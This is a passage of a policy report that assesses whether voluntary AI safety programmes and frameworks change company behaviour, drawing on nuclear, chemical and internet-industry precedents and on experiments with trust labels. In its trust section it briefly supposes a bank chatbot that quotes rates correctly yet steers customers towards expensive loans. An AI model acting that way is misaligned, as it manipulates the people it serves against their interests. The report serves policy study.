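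The Future of Life Institute graded companies' safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence. By June 2026, five of the nine companies it graded had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five had signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had also signed, but they had no framework two years later. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed and had no framework either.

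Five of the seven signatories in this group kept the promise, and neither of the non-signatories did the same. That fits with the promise having had an effect, but there are other explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, so the Seoul promise can't have caused those. Both non-signatories are Chinese companies, which face different regulations. The promise may have mattered most for companies such as Meta and xAI, which had no framework before the summit. A researcher could look for evidence of this by finding out when and why they began writing one.

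Even when a company publishes a framework, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it has broken its own rules. The Institute's experts found that the frameworks rarely specify in measurable terms what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group, and xAI's framework doesn't specify who decides. The Institute's best grade for a framework was a B−, for Anthropic.

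Companies can also weaken or drop their commitments, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all done with earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending partly on what they do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes these changes as an erosion of the voluntary system before governments have put anything durable in its place.

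All four companies belonged to the Forum in mid-2025, so membership did not prevent the retreat, although nobody knows whether they would have retreated further without it. A sensible argument for conditional pledges is that one company's pause achieves little if a less careful competitor carries on. The same argument implies that a voluntary programme will struggle to maintain any commitment that burdens its members heavily while their competitors stay out.

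The law is now a strong alternative explanation for any improvement in company practice. The EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois already apply to large developers or soon will. The Institute notes that the five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. One of them was xAI, which has shown little enthusiasm for voluntary programmes and did not answer the Institute's survey this year.

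Google recently added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework. The EU's code of practice lists the same risk, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* treats this overlap as evidence that the code influenced Google's framework. The code is backed by a law that carries fines, so the change can't be credited to voluntary action alone.

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024, before most of these duties applied, so the law explains little of the gap they found. Any study of 2026 would have to separate a programme's effect from the law's, for example by focusing on practices the law doesn't require or on companies too small for it to cover.

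Law can be a rival to voluntary programmes, but they can also prepare the way for it. The companies meant the White House commitments to last until regulation covered the same ground, and the first Transparency Index contributed to the AI Act's transparency rules.

### A study that could show an effect

Researchers could score companies that are about to join a programme and similar companies that are not, then score both groups again on the same criteria a year or two later. If both groups start at 40 points, and the joiners reach 55 while the others reach 50, the estimated effect of joining is 5 points, because the joiners would probably have gained about 10 anyway.

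This method, which economists call difference in differences, assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same rate without the programme. Researchers can test the assumption by scoring both groups several times before the programme starts. If the future joiners were already improving faster, a later gap is weak evidence of the programme's effect.

Researchers could do some of this work now, using old documents. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, ten months after it began. A researcher could use archived company websites to score both companies on Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators at several dates before and after they joined, and do the same for IBM and Nvidia, which had signed the White House commitments but did not join the Forum. The researcher would have to drop the indicator that gives a point for membership. With only two joiners, a small change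 would mean nothing, but a sudden improvement at both soon after May 2024, mainly on subjects the Forum works on, would be interesting.

PAI and the Hiroshima framework have enough participants for a larger study. Most of them don't develop advanced models, so the researchers would need criteria that suit a bank or a broadcaster as well as an AI developer. They should also include outcomes that a company can't improve by writing more, such as:

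- whether outside testing finished before staff began using a model widely,
- how many days the company took to tell customers about a serious incident,
- what share of a sample of images from its generator still carried a watermark after ordinary editing.

Measuring a practice the programme doesn't cover would help show whether taking part made a difference. If supporters of PAI's synthetic media framework improved as much on data workers' pay as on labelling, the framework probably wasn't the cause, and the supporters were probably companies that were improving generally.

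Random assignment would solve the selection problem more cleanly. If 40 organisations wanted PAI's help in applying its guidance and PAI could only help 20 this year, it could choose those 20 by lot and help the rest next year. The two groups should be alike on average, including in how keen they are, so a difference between them at the end of the first year would be good evidence that the help worked. The OECD could do something similar by offering detailed feedback to a random half of the organisations that report under version 2.0. Both experiments would show whether a particular service is worth paying for. They would not show the effect of membership itself, but the people who run these programmes may find the results for a particular service more useful.

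All of these designs would miss some of the benefit if companies outside a programme learn from it. PAI publishes its guidance for anyone to use, and a non-member that follows it narrows the gap between members and non-members. Finding no difference between the groups could therefore mean that the guidance did nothing or that it helped both equally. To help tell which, researchers could ask companies in both groups which guidance they used and check the answers against dated internal documents.

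### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, hardly anyone outside a company could check its internal documents. Most outside evaluators have tested a model shortly before its release, and the developer has often paid them. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

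Two companies have since gone further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

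| | Scoring public documents | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | What a company chooses to publish | Some of what staff see, depending on the agreement |
| Number of companies | 9 to 16 in the main scorecards | 2 |
| Company's control over the result | It decides what to publish beforehand | It can require redactions, and OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Comparing companies | Fairly easy, with the same criteria for all | Difficult, unless evaluators agree to ask the same questions |
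| Checking by others | Anyone can look up the documents | Readers have to trust the evaluators |

Embedded evaluators could settle many doubts about whether scores reflect practice. For instance, they could find out whether a safety team's objections have ever delayed a release, or whether the incident logs OpenAI described in its Hiroshima report exist and are complete. But Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, and nothing in the announcements suggests that a law would stop the companies from ending the arrangement. By contrast, a bank can't dismiss its examiners, who have a regulator's backing.

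The arrangements have their own selection effect, since a company with something serious to hide is unlikely to invite evaluators in. Both companies had also already signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, whose signatories now have a deadline for bringing in outside evaluators. The commitment may have led them to bring evaluators in, or they may have been willing to sign because they were already planning to. OpenAI is on PAI's partner list but Anthropic isn't, so partnership doesn't seem to have been decisive.

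METR now has people at both companies and is well placed to collect the evidence that studies of public documents lack. Its staff could record how each company tests models and handles incidents today, before the next round of guidance or promises. When a policy changes, they could check the drafts for references to PAI's guidance or a Forum report. Such references would be much stronger evidence of an effect than any comparison of scores. Whether METR can publish these details will depend on how narrowly Anthropic interprets its right to redact and on the scope OpenAI has agreed to.

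## What voluntary safety programmes in other industries achieved

US nuclear operators set up a voluntary safety programme in 1979 and chemical companies followed in 1989, so both have a much longer record than any programme for AI. The chemical companies that took part did not cut pollution faster than those that stayed out. Nuclear plants became much safer, probably in part because of their programme. The nuclear programme sends inspectors into plants and can make ignoring them expensive, while the chemical programme relied for years on companies' reports about themselves.

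### Chemicals: companies that graded themselves

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

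The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The codes set no performance targets. One asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

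King and Lenox could test the programme because US factories above a certain size must report their toxic chemical releases to the government, whether or not they belong to the association. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted emissions by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year. A firm scored badly if its facilities emitted more than that. This let them distinguish firms that managed their plants poorly from firms in industries that pollute more.

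Responsible Care members tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and they tended to pollute more than was typical for their type of business. This selection effect, the opposite of the one at the Frontier Model Forum, would have biased a simple comparison of emissions against the programme.

King and Lenox therefore looked at how fast firms improved. In their main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than others.

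The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, the programme did some good, mostly by putting pressure on non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought these results were hard to interpret because the stricter analysis depended on the few plants that had joined or left, and because King and Lenox had estimated changes in plants' size from unreliable production data. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and dealt with selection differently. They used the circumstances of a firm's other plants, which could make the firm more likely to join without directly affecting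 pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow keener to join without directly reducing pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, their toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7% to 9% relative to the others. The two economists later used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equal to about four years of average improvement in that sample.

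The method assumes that a firm does not transfer lessons about pollution control between its plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on this assumption, but a large chemical company might well share such lessons. The exact size of the increase is therefore less certain than the absence of a reduction, which both pairs of researchers found with different methods.

### Outside certification did not fix it

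In 2002, the industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, members had to obtain outside certification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal report that credits the research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

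Later studies give little support to that view. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification became compulsory, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. Vidovic and Khanna worked on both studies, so the results are not fully independent, and neither study rules out a small benefit.

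These findings are still a reason to doubt that outside audits are enough. One possible explanation is that auditors who certify a management system mainly confirm that a company has procedures, and a company can follow its procedures without polluting less. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits, and that emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. These figures cover only members, so they can't show whether the programme caused the fall.

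### Nuclear power: inspectors, ratings and insurance

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations began after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since. It had 22 members in January 2025, according to its own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

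A team visits each plant about every two years. A full review team has 18 to 25 experts, typically including staff from other operating companies. They examine maintenance, training, radiation protection and other areas, and watch the plant's operators deal with simulated emergencies. They judge the plant against standards that are often higher than the law requires. The institute rates each plant from 1 to 5 and explains the findings to the company's chief executive. Between visits, it monitors data from every plant, and it gives weaker plants more scrutiny and help.

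The ratings affect what members pay for insurance. The companies' collective insurer also reads the full reports, looking for problems that could make a plant harder to insure. If a company does not respond, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations can take the matter to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. The institute said in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit a company's ability to obtain insurance.

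The industry also has a regulator with legal powers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but if it learns of a violation of federal rules that a company has not reported, it must make sure the Commission finds out. King and Lenox write that the institute has twice shown the Commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown.

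According to the institute's figures, the typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the institute much of the credit. According to King and Lenox's summary, he thought it worked partly because there were few companies and regulation limited their competition. He also stressed the Commission's role as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", ready to punish a company that ignored its peers. The commentator Jack Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, puts more weight on liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear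 accidents, the operators in effect insure one another, so each has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. Devanney has a low opinion of the Commission's inspectors and may underrate their part in the improvement, but the institute confirms that insurance depends heavily on membership.

The evidence for the institute's success is weaker than it looks. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every firm in an industry joins a programme at the same time, the programme's effect is difficult to identify. Nobody can compare US nuclear operators that joined with operators that didn't, and some of the improvement may have come from regulation, better equipment or experience. The inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002, the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant turned out to have deteriorated badly, and the institute found that a poor safety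 culture had contributed. Still, the institute has a plausible way of changing conduct at every stage, from finding a fault to making a company fix it.

The institute's secrecy challenges PAI's theory of change, which relies on public comparison. The institute argues that staff speak frankly to inspectors only because outsiders won't see the reports. A private rating can put pressure on a company if its chief executive and insurer both read it, but the public has to trust the institute's account of how well the programme works.

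### Internet companies: a look inside, and a short verdict

The Global Network Initiative brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Its principles cover what a company should do when a government demands that it censor content or hand over users' data. Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to both the initiative and PAI, so some of PAI's largest partners have already accepted a kind of outside checking that PAI does not ask for.

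Independent assessors looked at 11 companies in the Global Network Initiative's fourth round of assessments, in 2021 and 2022. *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) states that they examined thousands of pages of documents, interviewed 114 key staff and reviewed 88 cases, or about ten interviews and eight cases per company. Cases are especially useful because they can show how a company responded to a government demand, as well as what its policy required.

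The public learns much less than the assessors. Access Now, a digital rights group that used to be a PAI partner, describes in *Starting from the top* how law and accounting firms get an insider's view of parts of each company, while the Global Network Initiative publishes a high-level summary. The assessors' reports are confidential. The Initiative's board, which includes company representatives, decides whether each company complies. In the second round, the Global Network Initiative (2016) found that all five companies did, but explained that compliance means making "good faith efforts" to implement the principles and improve over time. A company could meet that standard and still handle particular demands badly.

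Companies have also restricted what assessors can see. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014), some withheld information in the first round by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects communications with lawyers. After a review, the board may recommend changes to a company, according to the Initiative's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*, but a company faces few consequences for ignoring them. These assessments provide better evidence of conduct than PAI's reviews of public documents, but they can't show whether membership improved that conduct, because nobody has assessed similar companies outside the Initiative in the same way.

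### The case against multistakeholder initiatives

The Global Network Initiative is one of 40 international bodies covered by MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). Most of the 40 deal with farming, mining or consumer goods. MSI Integrity, a human rights organisation that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, spent ten years studying multistakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies or governments. It concluded that these initiatives can be good places to learn and build trust, but that they do not hold companies accountable or protect people from abuse.

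Much of its argument concerns how these bodies work:

- Only 13% of those that disclose who sits on their main decision-making body include people from the groups they are meant to protect.
- Most do not require any unannounced audits.
- Of the 18 with power to discipline members, 11 publish the names of those they have suspended or expelled.
- Of the 20 oldest, only five had directly measured their effect on those people in the previous five years.

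MSI Integrity also found that many initiatives cite their size as evidence of success, such as the number of factories they have audited. Some companies leave rather than deal with an abuse. Including critics does not solve this, because civil society groups have fewer resources than companies and usually need company votes to pass a reform.

Bennett Freeman, a co-founder of the Global Network Initiative, replied in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that it was too early to give up on multi-stakeholder initiatives. He argued that their founders meant them to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and that it is hard to prove an initiative prevented an abuse. He also admitted flaws, including that people think the Global Network Initiative protects privacy and free expression online in general, when it does not cover how companies moderate content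 or use customers' data for their own purposes.

ISEAL, an organisation for sustainability standards, argued in its *Response to MSI Integrity report* that the review should have said more about how initiatives differ. ISEAL pointed to a website with more than 700 studies of sustainability standards and similar schemes, and said the evidence showed benefits such as preventing the worst practices and conserving tree cover.

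ISEAL is right that a single verdict cannot cover 40 bodies with such different rules. But the number of studies doesn't show what they found, and MSI Integrity describes the outside research on farming and forestry initiatives as mixed and inconclusive. MSI Integrity's own evidence is much stronger on weak procedures than on outcomes, and a body that has not measured its effect may still have one. Neither reply claims that voluntary standards can replace regulation.

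PAI is not among the 40 bodies reviewed, and it would not meet MSI Integrity's definition, which requires a way to check that members comply. The review therefore does not show that PAI has failed. It suggests that PAI is best suited to learning, building trust and developing new norms, and that it would need stronger powers than most of the 40 have before outsiders could rely on it to police companies.

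### Which conditions PAI and the Global Partnership meet

According to King's article for the Tuck School of Business, effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, evaluate members clearly and impartially, often use third parties to check compliance, and give members a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear programme also involved shared liability.

| Condition | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Global Network Initiative | PAI |
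|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | About every two years | Not required | Yes, with limits on access | No |
| Cost of poor practice | Dearer insurance, possible suspension | Expulsion, but only in theory | An adverse finding or a recommendation | None in its joining rules |
| Shared liability | Yes, in effect | No, only a shared reputation | No | No |
| Regulator in the background | Yes, one that can close a plant | Yes, but it did not enforce the codes | Governments make the demands at issue | In some places |

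The chemical association and the nuclear institute both had the power to expel members, and neither had used it in the periods described here, so having that power does not explain why one programme succeeded and the other failed. The difference is that an expelled nuclear operator would struggle to get insurance. A company that left PAI would lose its seat in discussions but could go on selling AI as before.

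PAI's committees and workshops give members a place to revise guidance, which is the only one of King's conditions that PAI clearly meets. It partly meets another, because new laws put pressure on large developers, though not to follow PAI's guidance. Adding audits alone might not help PAI much, judging by Responsible Care.

The Global Partnership cannot inspect or expel companies because it has none as members. Its member governments could back voluntary commitments with regulation, but the Global Partnership has no authority to make them do so. The Hiroshima framework looks a lot like early Responsible Care, since companies vouch for their own answers and face removal only in theory. An important improvement is that anyone can read the Hiroshima reports, whereas chemical companies sent their self-assessments to the association.

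### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear institute has advantages that an AI programme could not easily copy. Its members do similar work and agree on measures of safety such as unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses. Everyone who runs a plant needs a licence, so the institute can easily tell who should belong. PAI's partners range from OpenAI to UNICEF, and no single inspection would suit them all. The institute also has a budget of about $110 million for 22 members, roughly 13 times what PAI spent in 2024 on a far larger group.

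A small group of AI developers would be a closer match, such as the Frontier Model Forum or the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. But these companies are competitors and might not welcome a rival's engineers as inspectors. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can penalise each other for breaking a joint agreement. They suggest that "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, may need to apply the penalties. Insurers could do some of this for AI, but only if they could judge a developer's risks and the developer needed their cover.

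The chemical studies are also a poor guide to PAI in one respect, because Responsible Care promised to reduce its members' pollution, while PAI's guidance is meant for non-members too. Testing PAI's effect would require a measure of harm that covers both groups, as the toxic release reports did for chemicals. If governments made every large AI developer publish its serious incidents, using the same definitions, researchers could start to compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemical plants.

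## Whose trust these programmes win

The trust that a voluntary programme wins for AI companies is a benefit only if they deserve it. Trust is the attitude of someone who relies on a company or an AI system although they could lose by it. The company or system is trustworthy if it merits that reliance. People can misjudge this by refusing a medical chatbot that would have helped them or by following one that is often mistaken. Checking whether trust is deserved is hard work, and Pfeuffer (2026) notes that it can mean reading the legal small print and hunting for missing details.

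Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that whether trust in an assistant is justified depends on its competence and its alignment, roughly whether it acts in the user's interests. A bank's chatbot might quote every interest rate correctly and still steer customers towards expensive loans. Knowing that the bank belongs to PAI would tell a customer little about the chatbot's competence or alignment.

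The public, business customers, investors and civil society groups also judge by different evidence. A member of the public may see only a logo, while a business customer can demand documents before signing a contract. Investors read annual reports. PAI's civil society partners sit in meetings with the companies, so they are the best placed of the four to notice whether company practice changes.

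### Labels and the public

Nobody appears to have tested whether the public trusts a company more because it belongs to PAI, or trusts AI more because a government belongs to the Global Partnership. The closest evidence comes from experiments on certification labels, which tell people that somebody has checked an AI system. PAI does not certify its partners, so they have less to show the public than the companies in these experiments.

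Some studies have found that labels help. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) combined interviews with a survey and found that labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about a system's performance were harder to address. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) also reports that labels lead more people to adopt AI by increasing their trust.

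Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), however, report in *In seal we trust?* that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If that holds more widely, a PAI or OECD logo would mainly reassure people who already trust PAI or the OECD.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine inheriting money and being able to let an adviser invest some of it. Some got a robo-advisor, a program that invests for its users, with no information about its quality. Others learned that a reliable agency had certified the program, or that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences. A fourth group got a certified human adviser. These differences had almost no effect on trust. The median investment was higher with the mathematically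 verified program, but only descriptively. People's trust changed much more when they learned whether the investment had succeeded.

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises another experiment in which experience mattered. The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. At first, a certificate made them trust the system more and watch it less closely, but these effects weakened once they had used it. If the system is unreliable, the early drop in vigilance may lead a user to make a serious mistake before learning to be careful.

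Labels may help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy, which could explain the mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes this idea, in which a label does little for a system that people already trust or strongly distrust. The experiments also used different products and labels, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

A label can affect how people see a technology even when nobody has checked whether the label is accurate. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of three specific scenarios, but it did make them think the technology would be easier to use and see it as more benevolent, a quality people normally look for in other people.

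Surveys give a more favourable picture of safeguards than the experiments do. In a 2025 survey across 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, most people said that safeguards such as human oversight and independent checking would make them more willing to trust AI. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors considered certification very important when choosing a financial adviser, but certification barely affected trust in their own experiment. People may sincerely want checking and still pay little attention to a certificate when making a decision. Neither survey measured the effect of belonging to a voluntary programme.

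### What customers and investors can learn

Business customers and investors have more reason than the public to study a company closely, and PAI has begun to write for them. It started by looking at what companies already tell investors. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, 2025) reviews more than 200 formal reports and policies from 50 companies, half of them technology companies. The review included financial filings, sustainability reports and reports on AI, but excluded ordinary web pages and publicity.

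| Subject mentioned in a company's reports | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws or regulations | 88% | 80% |
| Security breaches, data loss and system failure | 92% | 68% |
| Bias and unfairness | 80% | 48% |
| Environmental harm | 48% | 12% |
| Effects on workers | 44% | 20% |
| Risks and opportunities from customers' use of AI | 44% | 16% |
| Views or concerns of outside groups | 12% | 8% |

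Companies wrote most often about dangers to themselves. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest that the companies did this to protect themselves in case they had failed to disclose something. Many listed bias or privacy as a risk without explaining how likely or serious it was. Almost none gave figures on AI's effects on people. Some mentioned that they publish model cards but did not include the findings.

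The researchers calculated the percentages generously. They counted a company as covering a subject if its reports contained relevant language, and gave it the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. They also anonymised the companies and do not plan to repeat the review, so an investor cannot use it to choose between two firms or to see whether a firm has improved.

In July 2026, PAI followed this with a draft of its *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, which deliberately avoided creating a new reporting standard. According to PAI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, 96% of the world's 250 largest companies already report on sustainability, and they need help applying existing standards to AI.

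The draft has four parts. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans might work through them as follows:

- **Governance:** It would explain who on its board oversees AI and what information the board receives.
- **Strategy:** It would describe how AI affects its profits and its loan applicants, and perhaps what share of its revenue depends on high-risk uses.
- **Managing impacts, risks and opportunities:** It would explain how it finds problems, which ones go to the board and how an applicant can complain.
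- **Metrics and targets:** It would report how it measures its performance and what it is aiming for.

The bank should include only material information, meaning information that could reasonably be expected to influence its readers' decisions. PAI advises companies to disregard a standard's requirement if the result would not be material, since padding can hide what matters. This is sensible, but each company decides for itself what is material. One bank might decide that its error rate for loan applicants is material while a competitor decides it is not, and investors could then compare the two only on what both chose to report.

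There is little evidence that better disclosure wins customers or investment. Partnership on AI's *Companies are Using AI More Than Ever* asserts that companies that disclose AI's impacts and risks are more likely to earn the confidence of customers, partners and regulators, but gives no data. Companies that sell mainly to businesses have higher transparency scores, which suggests that business customers ask for information but doesn't show that they prefer suppliers that provide more of it.

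Companies seem to expect investors to respond to good news. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings in which US companies announced significant events. Around two thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. A company that candidly discloses its AI failures could look worse than its competitors, at least until they have to do the same. PAI's draft does not remove that risk, because it is voluntary.

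### Why Access Now left

Access Now resigned from PAI in October 2020, after about a year as a partner. When it joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to go with them. It had hoped PAI would help civil society change how companies behave.

In its resignation letter, Access Now told PAI's leaders that civil society's role was shrinking. It had not seen PAI change member companies' attitudes or encourage them to consult civil society systematically. It also disagreed with other members about what to ask for. Access Now wanted human rights assessments, firm limits on some uses of AI and a ban on technologies that enable mass surveillance, such as facial recognition. It concluded that it could not bring PAI's publications into line with those positions.

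The complaint about companies' attitudes is serious because it comes from an organisation that had taken part in PAI, though the letter gives no examples and covers only a year. The disagreement over bans would probably have arisen however well PAI was run, because Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition and other members were campaigning against it. A body that seeks agreement between them is unlikely to support a ban.

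Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said corporate members had already made some incremental changes, and pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge that PAI oversaw. Lyons also said PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but would not name those that had taken part.

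On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI decides case by case where taking a position would do the most good. PAI had already shown it was willing to reject some uses of AI by opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, but it had published only an educational resource on facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling the technology to US police in June 2020, during mass protests, but Lyons did not credit PAI with that decision in the reply.

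Lyons's examples were weak evidence that companies had changed their conduct, because joining a technical challenge mostly shows that a company took part. The request for more time was more reasonable, since some changes, such as DeepMind's rules for data workers, came after Access Now had left.

Three other prominent rights groups, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, have also disappeared from the partner list. VentureBeat named them as members in 2020, along with the American Civil Liberties Union and the research institute Data & Society. Of these five, the Partnership on AI (PAI) listed only the last two in its 2025 annual report. The list gives no reasons, and a group may leave because it lacks staff time. Still, PAI's claim to speak with civil society depends on which groups stay as well as how many. Civil society's presence in the Global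 Partnership is weaker evidence of approval, because observers there have no vote.

### The ethics-washing argument

Access Now's departure is often part of a wider criticism known as ethics washing, in which companies use talk of ethics to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Applied to a body like PAI, the argument runs:

1. Companies fund the body and join it.
2. The body cannot punish them for ignoring its guidance.
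3. Membership makes them look more responsible than they are.
4. Governments and campaigners therefore press less hard for binding law.

The argument does not require anyone at PAI to be insincere. It fits the Global Partnership, as a body of governments, less well.

Companies provide about half of PAI's revenue, though its rules limit their say over projects. Its many nonprofit partners could balance the companies' influence, but they may come to depend on the same industry. Varela's *Should Nonprofits Accept Claude Corps Fellows and Other AI Industry Gifts?* describes AI companies' offers of grants, tools and free staff to nonprofits, including a $150 million programme from Anthropic. A campaign group that relies on such help might hesitate to criticise the donor at a PAI meeting.

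PAI also cannot punish a company for ignoring its guidance. The best defence of this is that companies speak more openly when they have nothing to fear, as some apparently did at PAI's workshop on suicide and self-harm. That is a good reason to have a place for frank discussion, but it gives outsiders little reason to treat taking part as a sign of good conduct.

It is less certain whether PAI membership improves a company's image. Nobody has measured its effect on reputation, and many people may never have heard of PAI. Google and Meta have both cited PAI when describing their own practices, presumably because they expected it to reassure people. The label experiments suggest that it might reassure those who trust PAI or one of its nonprofit partners. Dorsch and Deroy's result suggests that responsible-sounding language can improve people's impressions without any change to the product.

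The claim about law has the least support. The EU and several US states passed AI laws while PAI was operating. PAI contributed to the EU's code of practice and has repeatedly asked governments to act. The American Civil Liberties Union campaigned for bans on facial recognition while it was a PAI member. This fits the argument, made in reply to MSI Integrity's review, that such bodies are meant to supplement governments.

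These laws might have come sooner or been stricter without voluntary programmes, and PAI's own staff have acknowledged that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to stave off regulation. Evidence that PAI had helped them do so might include a lobbyist's letter citing PAI membership as a reason to reject a bill, and a lawmaker repeating the point. Without such evidence, critics have a stronger case that membership could earn companies too much trust than that it has delayed legislation.

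### When to trust the checkers

PAI's 2026 papers on assurance offer a way to base trust on something better than membership. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, published in February, defines justified trust as trust that is "well-founded and demonstrable". Affected communities should be able to have such trust, as well as the organisations that buy AI.

PAI introduces the problem with a 2025 survey in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years. Assurance might not change many of those answers, because a person can believe that an AI system works as promised and still expect it to take their job.

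Checking a system also moves the problem back a step, because people need a reason to trust the checker. In Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, published in March, PAI names impartiality, competence and professionalism as the qualities a checker needs. It recommends that professional bodies:

- test checkers regularly against a shared list of skills,
- keep public registers of their members,
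- investigate complaints and protect a channel for whistleblowers,
- publish the results of disciplinary cases,
- require insurance against professional mistakes once insurers offer suitable cover.

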